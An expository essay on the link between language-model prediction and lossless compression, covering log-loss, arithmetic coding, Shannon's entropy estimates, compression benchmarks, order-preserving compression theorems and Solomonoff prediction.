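# Compression and what neural networks learn: log-loss, information theory and the limits of the view

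## Log-loss, code length and the claims made for compression

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. Lossless compression, the kind a zip program performs, stores a file in fewer bits while keeping the original exactly recoverable. Any set of next-symbol probabilities can be converted into a compression method, and the better the probabilities fit a file, the smaller the compressed file. Since large language models begin their training by learning to predict the next symbol, many researchers describe that training as compression. Some also draw conclusions about what the models understand or how intelligent they are.

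### What a prediction costs in bits

The symbols of a language model are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes, from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. After "the cat sat on the" it might give 0.3 to "mat", 0.1 to "floor" and almost nothing to "of". The training program then computes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these numbers over the text is the log-loss, or cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

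The logarithm comes from counting bits. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each additional bit halves the remaining possibilities. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with probability 1/4 takes 2, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. In general, a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

No other choice of code lengths gives a shorter average. A reader of the compressed file has to know where each codeword stops, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all bit strings. A two-bit codeword rules out a quarter, and a codeword of k bits rules out a fraction 2⁻ᵏ. These fractions can add up to at most 1, so shorter codewords for common symbols require longer ones for rare symbols. The average length is shortest when each symbol's fraction equals its probability.

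The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. The code length of a whole text under a model is therefore the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. This equals the log-loss times the number of tokens, apart from the base of the logarithm.

### Arithmetic coding

The ideal code length, −log₂ p, is rarely a whole number of bits. A symbol with probability 0.9 should take 0.152 bits, but nobody can write down a fraction of a bit. Huffman coding, an older method, gives every symbol a whole number of bits, so it uses at least one bit per symbol. Arithmetic coding avoids the rounding by encoding the entire message as a single number between 0 and 1.

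Suppose a model gives the three symbols of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in turn. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. If the first symbol's piece is the lower half, the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 1/2. It then divides that interval in proportion to the model's probabilities for the second position. If the second symbol's piece is the second quarter, the encoder keeps the interval from 1/8 to 1/4. If the third symbol's piece is the third quarter of that, the final interval runs from 6/32 to 7/32.

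The final width is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32, the probability the model gave to the whole message. Five binary digits are enough to identify an interval of that width. The binary fraction 0.00110 equals 6/32, and every number that begins with those digits lies inside the interval, so the compressed message is 00110. If a second model had given the same symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its interval would be 1/16 wide and the message would take 4 bits, one fewer because one of the probabilities doubled.

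The decoder runs the same process. It reads 00110 as 6/32, finds that this lies in the lower half and writes down the first symbol. It feeds that symbol to its own copy of the model, gets the same probabilities for the second symbol that the encoder had, and repeats the process. This works only if the decoder has the model, which for a modern network means gigabytes of weights.

Interval boundaries usually don't fall on round binary fractions as they do in the example, and this adds a small overhead. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) encodes the four letters AIXI under a toy model and ends with an interval from 0.322 to 0.341. The interval's width of 0.019 corresponds to an ideal length of 5.7 bits, and the resulting code has 7. In general, the code length is the ideal length rounded up to a whole bit, plus one more bit, so the excess stays below two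 bits for the whole message, whatever its length. Finite-precision arithmetic adds a further overhead that is negligible on ordinary computers.

### The best possible code, and the price of a wrong model

A bent coin lands heads 90% of the time. A model that assigns heads a probability of 0.9 has a log-loss of 0.152 bits on each head and 3.322 bits on each tail, which averages 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss. This average is the coin's entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits per toss on average.

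If a coin lands heads 90% of the time but a model treats it as fair, encoding each toss takes 1 bit, whatever the outcome. This average code length is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x), where p is the source's true probabilities and q is the model's. The excess over the entropy, here 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Overconfidence also lengthens the code. A model that gives heads a probability of 99% uses only 0.0145 bits per head but 6.64 per tail, an average of 0.677 and an excess of 0.208. If a model gives tails zero probability, the code length becomes infinite at the first tail.

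Log-loss, or cross-entropy, is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, and training can reduce only the KL divergence. The total doesn't show how large each part is. A loss of one bit per toss is the best possible for a fair coin but poor for the bent coin. We can tell the difference because we know the coins' true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so we can't calculate exactly how much of a language model's loss further training could remove.

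### Shannon's guessing game

The link between prediction and language begins with Shannon's attempt to estimate the entropy of English. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would take 4.76 bits to encode. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, and accounting for the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.32. Tables of letter combinations stopped at triples, but much of what makes English predictable spans whole phrases and sentences. So in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person as the predictor, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

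The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right letter after each mistake. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and observed that this version contains as much information as the original. An "identical twin" of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could restore the full text from it. The twin corresponds to the decoder in arithmetic coding, which uses the same model as the encoder.

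In a second test, the subject guessed at each symbol until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. The first guess was correct for 79 of 102 symbols, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. He used counts of this kind to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy. When the subject could see about 100 letters of preceding text, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

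These numbers are rough. Shannon himself pointed to considerable sampling error, and he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, which his subject was not. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, objected that the 1.3 rests on one person and recruited a large group online to repeat the experiment. Even with more subjects, counts of guesses give only bounds on the entropy, not its value. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had their subjects bet money on the next letter instead, because the size of a bet indicates the probability a subject assigns to that letter, which a guess alone does not.

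Language models can now do the predicting that Shannon's human subject did. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with arithmetic coding compresses Wikipedia-like text to about a tenth of its original size, compared with a third for the common program gzip. A tenth is 0.8 bits per 8-bit character. That is within Shannon's range, but the comparison is loose because his 27-symbol alphabet had no capitals or punctuation.

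### Perplexity and bits per byte

Machine-learning software mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits. Papers also report perplexity, the exponential of the log-loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the average loss is the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to 20 possible tokens each time. The bent coin has a perplexity of 2 under the fair-coin model and 1.38 under the correct one. Perplexity adds no information to the log-loss, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the log-loss.

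Losses per token mislead when two models cut text into different tokens. A model with long tokens makes fewer predictions, each of them harder. The usual remedy is to divide the total code length by the number of bytes in the text:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

*Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest for compact language models, gives real values. A vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 tokens about 3.7. The contest's baseline model used the smaller vocabulary and reached 1.2244 bits per byte, or about 2.04 nats per token. A model with the larger vocabulary that compressed the text equally well would have a loss of 3.14 nats per token, so comparing the per-token losses would wrongly suggest that the baseline was better.

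Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, although many papers call it independent. They score models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model needs log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits for each token, so its bits per byte equal that number times the tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the first factor and lowers the second, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text, the product is smallest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers, both with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any learning.

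The number is still correct as a code length, because the tokenizer is part of the compressor and a file does come out shorter with one tokenizer than with another. But some of the saving comes from the tokenizer, not the network. On the answer letters of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models range from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte depending on vocabulary size, although they all answer 22.95% of the questions correctly.

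### Counting the model as well as the data

Everything so far takes for granted that the decoder already has the model. Four further ideas deal with the cost of getting it there.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and stops. It is defined for a single object, without using probabilities. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which offers money for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, uses the digits of π as an example on its website. A thousand of them look random, and a reader who does not recognise them cannot compress them or predict the next one, but a short program can print them all. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A search may find shorter and shorter programs, but it cannot in general prove that the latest one is the shortest.

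A two-part code sends the model first and then the data encoded with that model. Suppose the bent coin comes up heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses, and stating its bias to about one part in a thousand takes 10 bits. The total is 10 + 469 = 479 bits, compared with 1,000 bits under the fair-coin model, which has no bias to state. With ten tosses and nine heads, the total is 10 + 4.7 = 14.7 bits, and the fair-coin model gives a shorter code of 10 bits.

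A prequential code avoids sending the model. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first item with it, both sides train on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated model, and so on. For the coin, both sides could begin at 50% and, after h heads in n tosses, predict heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The 1,000 tosses then take about 474 bits, slightly less than with the two-part code, and the ten tosses take 6.8 bits. For a neural network, the message contains the training program and the encoded data but no weights. The receiver has to repeat the training run, which Delétang and colleagues considered too computationally demanding for their large models. As the Hutter Prize website points out, a learner that merely memorises does badly here, because the sender encodes each item before the learner has trained on it.

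Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description, L(model) + L(data given the model). In the two-part example, it picks the fair coin after ten tosses and the bent coin after a thousand, although the share of heads is the same. The bent coin takes 10 extra bits to describe, and ten tosses are too few for its better fit to save that many. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) note in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that MDL matches the familiar Bayesian rule of choosing the most probable hypothesis given the data, where hypotheses with longer descriptions have lower prior probabilities.

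### Three claims

People draw three conclusions from this arithmetic, some much stronger than others, and they often treat evidence for a weaker one as evidence for a stronger one.

The most modest claim is that predicting and compressing are the same task. Delétang and colleagues hold this view and write that current language models train on "a maximum-compression objective". This claim is about code lengths and leaves open how a model arrives at its probabilities. A model that had stored a book word for word, and gave each next word a probability of 1, would compress that book to almost nothing. They also concede that a good compression rate does not strongly guarantee that a model will generate good text.

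Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said, and he argued that compressing the statistics of text well requires understanding what in the world produces them. Hurwitz and colleagues note that the computer scientist Matt Mahoney made a similar argument in 1999. Sutskever has also made a more formal case based on Kolmogorov complexity.

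The Hutter Prize website illustrates the idea with a passage about HTML with twelve words missing. A reader can recover a few of them by matching patterns and more by knowing English grammar, but needs some knowledge of markup languages for the rest. This is good evidence that understanding helps compression. Sutskever instead infers understanding from good compression, which requires a reason why memory or surface statistics could not compress the text equally well. It is easy to take this step without noticing, as when Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, go in one sentence from training as "a form of compression" to regularities distilled into the model's weights. Their experiments suggest that a model can also lower its loss by using information in its input text, and store less in its weights as a result.

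The boldest claim is that compression measures intelligence and can therefore be used to predict what a model will do. The Hutter Prize is based on this claim. Its front page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, explains the appeal by contrasting intelligence, "a slippery concept", with file sizes, which "are hard numbers". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, treat the proven equivalence of language modelling and compression as a compelling rationale for the success of large models, because they hold that better compression facilitates intelligence. They define intelligence as average benchmark scores, which can be checked. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed a measure based on perplexity as a shared benchmark for general intelligence across companies.

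Even a perfect ranking of models by ability would not be enough to predict what any one of them will do. Log-loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. If a model improves by ten bits on one token in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.01 bits, yet that token may determine whether the model carries out a request or refuses it.

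## Turning predictors into compressors and back: proofs and tests

Turning predictors into compressors works very well in practice, but attempts to turn compressors into predictors have produced poor predictors. If predicting and compressing are the same task, a good compressor should also make a good predictor. A theorem from October 2026 partly explains why the two directions differ.

### A text model as a general compressor

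Delétang and colleagues ran the best-known test of language models as compressors in 2023. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on web pages, computer code and books. They kept its weights fixed and used its probabilities to compress the data with arithmetic coding. The data were a gigabyte each of text from the start of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia (enwik9), greyscale patches of photographs with one byte per pixel, and speech from audiobooks.

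The neural models could take in only a short context, so the researchers cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately. This makes text harder to compress. For example, gzip, which searches the previous 32 kilobytes for repeated strings, shrinks enwik9 to 32.3% of its size when run on the whole file but only to 48.1% when run on the short pieces. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with the conventional programs run on whole files. LZMA2 is the method behind 7zip, and PNG and FLAC are lossless formats for images and audio.

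| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

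Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although its training data consisted of text. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, but the ranking is the same.) The researchers consider it possible but unlikely that the training data included some images or recordings encoded as text on web pages. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up the regularities of a sequence as it processes it, with no change to its weights. Consistent with this, the compression rate mostly improved as the model got further into a piece.

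Not every good text predictor has this ability. The small network, trained only on the first tenth of enwik9, compressed the full file to 17.0% of its original size, well ahead of gzip. But on images and speech, its output was more than twice as large as the input. Output grows this much only if the model keeps giving low probabilities to the bytes that actually come next. On random bytes, which no method can compress, the small network more than doubled the file size, while Chinchilla increased it by 0.8%.

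The text result needs more caution than the others because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and the 8.3% may partly reflect memorized articles. Memorization is less likely to explain the image and speech results, so they are better evidence of a general ability to continue patterns. The image result is weak evidence that the model understands pictures, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a compressor can save a good deal of space from that alone.

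### Counting the weights

Delétang and colleagues also calculated the length of a two-part code, counting the weights at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so with them included, a gigabyte of text compresses to 140 times the size of the original. Ordinary compression programs hardly shrink weights. On a network with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced them to 92.2% of their original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%.

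A large model can still save more bytes than it takes up if there is enough data. Gzip, run on a whole file, compresses text to 32.3% of its original size, while Chinchilla compresses it to 8.3%, a saving of 0.24 bytes per byte of text. At that rate, Chinchilla needs about 580 gigabytes of similar text to offset its own 140 gigabytes. Compared with a stronger conventional compressor, it saves less per byte and needs more text.

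Because they could not run their largest models on that much data, the researchers looked for the same tradeoff in small networks trained on Wikipedia. For each size of test file, the total size fell at first as the network grew, then rose once additional parameters took up more space than they saved. The best network was larger for larger files. This illustrates the minimum description length principle and differs from the usual account of scaling, in which a larger model keeps lowering the log-loss. Counting two bytes per parameter is a choice, however, and other ways of accounting for the model add less to the total.

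Tsai (2026) used a language model without additional training to bring the total, including the model, down much further, to about 18% of enwik9. That beats gzip by a wide margin but is still well behind programs that start with almost no knowledge and learn from the file as they compress it.

### Compression contests in 2026

Two long-running contests use enwik9 and count the decompression program as part of the result. The one with more entries, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, ranks more than 200 programs and sets no tight limits on hardware or time. In the March 2026 version, nncp, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), led with a total of 107.3 million bytes. A program called cmix, which combines the predictions of many models, came second with 108.2 million, and gzip needed 322.6 million. By September, according to Hurwitz and colleagues, a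 new entry called fx2-cmix-transformer had reached about 97 million bytes, or a little under 0.78 bits per character.

The program nncp uses a prequential code, so its decompressor contains no trained weights and is only 0.6 million bytes. The decompressor has to repeat the training, which makes it slow. Mahoney's timings work out to about 67 hours to compress the file and 66 to restore it. Gzip compresses the file in under two minutes and decompresses it in 17 seconds.

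The Hutter Prize is stricter. Programs get less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours, and, as Fraser notes in *The Hutter Prize* (2026), they may not use graphics processors. In spring 2026, the contest's website listed a record of 110.8 million bytes, set in September 2024 by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll. The best result before the current contest, from 2019, was 116.7 million, so five years of work removed about 5%. The cmix program that came second in Mahoney's March table used about 31 gigabytes of memory and took a week, well over both limits.

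Under these rules, parameters trained in advance help only if they save more bytes than they add to the file. *cmix-obias*, a later submission that builds on the record holders' code, contains one small pre-trained network, whose weights occupy 23,002 bytes. At two bytes each, that is about 11,500 parameters, while Chinchilla has six million times as many.

The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* objects that this excludes the models that have driven progress in AI. For example, if a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it must compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its size. The essay proposes to stop counting model size and to test entries on changes made to Wikipedia after the deadline, which entrants could not have memorised. Each entrant would also receive the reigning champion's predictions and be scored only on the bits saved beyond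 them.

The objection is sound if the aim is to rank large language models. But the current score measures a complete description of the file only because it includes the program's size, whereas the proposed contest would measure log-loss on new text. The two measures can rank the same programs in opposite order, as Chinchilla's scores of 8.3% without its size and 14,008.3% with it show.

The contests also bear on how well compressed size measures ability. In March the best program on Mahoney's list reached 10.7% after learning only from the file itself. That is 2.4 percentage points behind Chinchilla's rate, not counting the size of Chinchilla's weights. The comparison is rough because Chinchilla had a very short context and may have trained on the same articles. Still, the difference in compressed size is modest, even though a program trained only on one gigabyte of an encyclopedia has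 few of a large language model's other abilities.

### Why gzip makes a poor writer

Any compressor can also serve as a predictor. Since a code of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the probability of a next byte b after a text x should be

2 to the power of (length of compressed x − length of compressed xb).

Delétang and colleagues used this formula to build a generator from gzip. The program adds each possible next byte to the text in turn, compresses the result and measures how much the compressed file grows. It then picks a byte at random, giving higher probability to bytes that add less length, and repeats.

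In one test, researchers gave gzip and Chinchilla the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and had them generate the right half. Neither produced a coherent picture, partly because the set-up treated each row independently. Chinchilla's output looked much less noisy than gzip's, although the researchers judged this only by eye.

One cause is that gzip is a weak model of its data. It compresses enwik9 to 32.3% of its original size, or 2.6 bits per character, compared with 0.66 for Chinchilla. Even a generator that used all the information in gzip's code would write poor text.

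The formula makes matters worse. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so a whole phrase from earlier in the text may take very few bits, while its first letter alone takes as many as any other letter. A program that tests one byte at a time misses the saving. Compressed files also consist of whole bytes, so adding a letter often leaves the length unchanged or increases it by 8 bits, and the formula can only give relative weights such as 1 and 1/256.

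Even a much better code suffers from this rounding. Suppose a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, independently each time. If code lengths are whole numbers of bits, the formula can make the two symbols equally likely or one twice as likely as the other, but it cannot produce a ratio of 3 to 2. The closest it can get is 2/3 and 1/3, with an excess loss of 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols. Arithmetic coding loses at most two bits on the same message, because it rounds only once.

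### From a predictor to an order-preserving code

The source with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 comes from *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), which gives a conversion without this accumulating error. The conversion works for monotone compressors, which preserve order. If message x comes before message y in alphabetical order, the codeword for x comes before the codeword for y. Arithmetic coding has this property, but not all compressors do.

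Their theorem concerns a source that produces complete messages, such as documents up to a certain length. A predictor is within δ bits of optimal if its expected total loss on a message is at most the source's entropy plus δ. A compressor is within δ bits of optimal if its expected code length is at most the entropy plus δ. All programs must be efficient, which here means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message length. The theorem states:

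- From an efficient predictor within δ bits of optimal, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits.
- From an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ bits of optimal, one can build an efficient predictor within δ bits.

The δ covers the complete message, so the two extra bits are negligible for a long document.

Mazor and colleagues turn a predictor into a compressor using arithmetic coding, described in terms of cumulative probabilities. For example, suppose messages have two letters, and each letter is a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. The method lists the four possible messages alphabetically and gives each one an interval as wide as its probability, starting where the previous interval ends. It then writes the midpoint of each interval in binary. For a message with probability p, it keeps only the first −log₂ p digits, rounded up,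 plus one.

| Message | Probability | Interval | Midpoint in binary | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 9/16 | 0 to 9/16 | 0.01001 | 01 |
| ab | 3/16 | 9/16 to 12/16 | 0.10101 | 1010 |
| ba | 3/16 | 12/16 to 15/16 | 0.11011 | 1101 |
| bb | 1/16 | 15/16 to 1 | 0.11111 | 11111 |

Cutting off the later digits lowers the number by less than half the width of the interval, so it stays inside the interval. The codewords are in alphabetical order because the intervals were in that order. The average length is 2.94 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.62 bits. The overhead of 1.31 bits is large only because the message is so short.

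When messages are long, there are too many earlier ones to add up their probabilities individually. But every message that comes before y matches y up to some position and then has a smaller letter there, so the program can compute the sum in one pass through y. At each position, it multiplies the probability of the preceding letters by the total probability of all smaller letters, and adds the result to a running sum. For bb, the first position contributes 3/4 and the second contributes 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, for a sum of 15/16. The program only needs the next-letter probabilities, which a language model provides.

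Each codeword is at most two bits longer than −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the message. This is true of every message, so the expected code length is at most the model's expected loss plus two bits, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

### From the code back to a predictor

To turn a compressor into a predictor, Mazor and colleagues generate a long string of random bits by tossing a fair coin, then read it from the left until the bits so far form a codeword. They decode that codeword and output the message. A given codeword of k bits appears at the start of the string with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its message is output with at least that probability. The loss on the message is therefore at most k bits, the length of its codeword. Since this holds for every message, the expected loss is no higher than the expected code length.

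Some random strings don't begin with any codeword. For these, the program outputs the last message in alphabetical order whose codeword comes before the random string, or the first message if there is none. In the two-letter example, five coin tosses give 32 possible strings, which we can number from 0 to 31. Strings 0 to 19 produce aa, 20 to 25 produce ab, 26 to 30 produce ba, and string 31 produces bb. The messages therefore have probabilities of 20/32, 6/32, 5/32 and 1/32, while the true probabilities are 18/32, 6/32, 6/32 and 2/32. The excess loss is 0.03 bits, much less than the 1.31 bits that the theorem allows.

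We can now sample messages, but a predictor has to give the probability of each next letter. The probability that a message begins with "a", for example, is the share of random strings that produce a message beginning with "a". With codewords of up to 10,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, so the program cannot count them one by one.

Order preservation means that as the random strings increase from 0, the messages they produce never move backwards in alphabetical order. The strings that produce messages with a given beginning therefore form an unbroken block. In the example, strings 0 to 25 produce the messages that begin with a, which gives a probability of 26/32. The program finds the end of a block by testing a string in the middle of the range, discarding the half that cannot contain the end, and repeating. This takes about 10,000 steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

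Dividing one block by another gives the next-letter probabilities. Of the 26 strings whose message begins with a, 20 produce aa, so the probability of a second a is 20/26. Errors don't build up from letter to letter, as they do in the gzip generator, because every next-letter probability comes from the same distribution over complete messages.

The method is efficient only in the theoretical sense. A 2,048-byte piece has 16,384 bits, and one search for the end of a block takes about that many steps. Each step decodes a string with another search of similar length, so finding one boundary would take roughly 270 million runs of the compressor. The theorem also doesn't apply to gzip, because gzip's codes don't preserve order.

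### Why order matters: one-way functions

Mazor and colleagues show that whether a conversion can work without preserving order depends on an unproved assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no efficient program can find a matching input except with negligible probability. A proof that such functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP. Most researchers expect that they exist, and much of modern cryptography relies on them.

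If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. A source could pick a random 1,000-bit seed, run a generator on it to get 2,000 bits, and output those bits followed by the seed.

The compressor for this source keeps the last 1,000 bits, which are the seed, and discards the rest. The decompressor runs the generator on the seed to recover the discarded bits. Both programs are fast, and the code length of 1,000 bits equals the entropy exactly.

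An efficient predictor that reads the same message from left to right gets the generator's output before the seed. These 2,000 bits look like coin tosses to it, so encoding each one takes close to one bit. The total is already about twice the message's entropy before the predictor reaches the seed. The gap grows in proportion to the seed's length.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the seed has n bits and an efficient predictor has an average loss below 1.9n bits on the generator's 2n-bit outputs. The probabilities a predictor assigns to all strings of 2n bits average 2⁻²ⁿ, so at most 1 in 32 truly random strings can get at least 32 times that average. But for large n, an average loss below 1.9n bits requires about 5% or more of the generator's outputs to get at least that much. Checking whether a string's predicted probability reaches this threshold would then efficiently distinguish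 the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

The code for this source does not preserve order, because messages are ordered by the generator's output and codewords by the seed, and the generator scrambles the relation between the two. The direction of reading also affects the loss of a learner with limited computation, even though the information is the same. If the source put the seed first, an efficient predictor would incur a loss of 1,000 bits on it and could then calculate the remaining 2,000 bits with no further loss.

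Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse, using a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. Suppose there are no one-way functions, not even a weaker kind that is hard to reverse only for infinitely many input lengths. Then any efficient compressor within δ bits of optimal, whether or not it preserves order, can be turned into an efficient predictor that is very close to one within δ bits of optimal. The claim that language modelling is compression would then be nearly true for all efficient compressors. If one-way functions do exist, as most cryptographers believe, the claim holds for compressors that preserve order.

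Mazor and colleagues suggest that this result explains why generators built from compressors do poorly. It explains why no general conversion can exist for programs like gzip, but it doesn't establish that this is why gzip's output on photographs or encyclopedia articles is poor. The proof uses a source designed to hide its regularity, but gzip also misses regularities that language models find easily.

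### Learning from the ability to detect compressible data

The theorem starts with a compressor already built for the source, but a learner usually has only data and has to find the regularities itself. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that in principle solves this problem universally. His predictor averages the predictions of every prediction program, giving a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. It therefore assigns any data at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that this program assigns, so its total loss is at most k bits higher than the program's, however long the data are. For example, its total loss over an entire library is at most 10,000 bits higher than that of any predictor with a 10,000-bit description.

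No computer can run this method, for the same reason that no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey which parts of the idea still hold when programs have limited time. The central problem is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string in at most t steps. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard such problems are to solve.

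Goldberg and colleagues describe results in which an algorithm that only distinguishes structured strings from random ones is enough to build a learning algorithm. This is surprising because a yes-or-no answer seems far less useful than a learner. Knowing that a short program for our data exists doesn't give us the program, so we can't use it to predict anything.

To learn an unknown but simple function from examples, the construction builds a pseudorandom generator from the function itself. The generator's outputs have short descriptions because they can be computed from this simple function, so the detector of structured strings can distinguish them from random strings. Such generators come with a reconstruction procedure, which converts any program that can make this distinction into one that approximates the function. Applying the procedure to the detector produces a predictor for new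 examples.

This is a stronger link between compression and learning than a comparison of code lengths, since it turns an ability to recognise compressible data into a program that predicts. In some settings the survey reports full equivalences, where learning is efficient exactly when a certain compression problem is easy. Learning is also linked to the limits of computation, because sufficiently powerful learning algorithms would imply that certain functions have no small circuits, which complexity theorists have found very hard to prove.

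The survey also describes how time limits change the theory of compression. With unlimited time, describing strings x and y together takes about the same number of bits whether we describe x first and then add what is needed for y given x, or do the reverse. Time-limited versions of this rule fail in general. For example, expanding the seed into a pseudorandom string is quick, but recovering the seed from that string is infeasible.

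These results don't explain why neural networks succeed. In their most general form, the learning problems cover every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, or every source that an efficient program can sample from. Under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient algorithm solves them. Goldberg and colleagues note that more restricted problems are more likely to have efficient solutions. Language is presumably one of these restricted problems, but the theory doesn't show which restriction makes it learnable.

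### The model as a black box

Mazor and colleagues treat a language model as a black box that takes a text and returns probabilities. Their conversion to a compressor uses only these probabilities. Two networks that always return the same probabilities therefore give the same codewords, even if one has stored many of its answers and the other calculates them from general rules. The efficiency requirement rules out some ways of computing the same distribution, such as a table with an entry for every possible text, but it leaves a vast number of others.

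The reverse conversion produces a predictor that may have a log-loss as low as that of a trained network, but it finds each probability by running a compressor repeatedly and narrowing down the ends of a block. You could not infer this procedure from how well it predicts. The theorem relates two uses of a distribution, prediction and storage, and applies however the distribution is produced. The δ + 2 bits also don't include the size of the predictor, which for Chinchilla would be 140 gigabytes, because the theorem lets both the compressor and the decompressor consult the predictor without counting its size.

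## The length of the model itself, and why shorter descriptions should generalise

A model that takes few bits to describe can store few of the chance patterns in its training data. If it still predicts that data well, it has probably picked up regularities that will hold in new data too. Several theorems make this idea precise. Some apply to an ideal predictor that nobody can run, some to any trained network, and some to Bayesian learning, which is not how networks are usually trained.

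### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's predictor, the weighted average of all prediction programs, has the most general guarantee. Its total log-loss exceeds that of any prediction program by at most the program's length in bits. If some program can compute the source's true probabilities, then the predictor's expected excess log-loss, summed over every symbol the source will ever produce, is at most K, the length of the shortest such program. K is called the Kolmogorov complexity of the source.

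Because the total excess is finite, the average excess per symbol shrinks towards zero as the data grows. For a source with a 10,000-bit description, the expected excess averages at most 0.01 bits per symbol over the first million symbols and 0.00001 over the first billion. Solomonoff's version of the bound limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result justifying the method.

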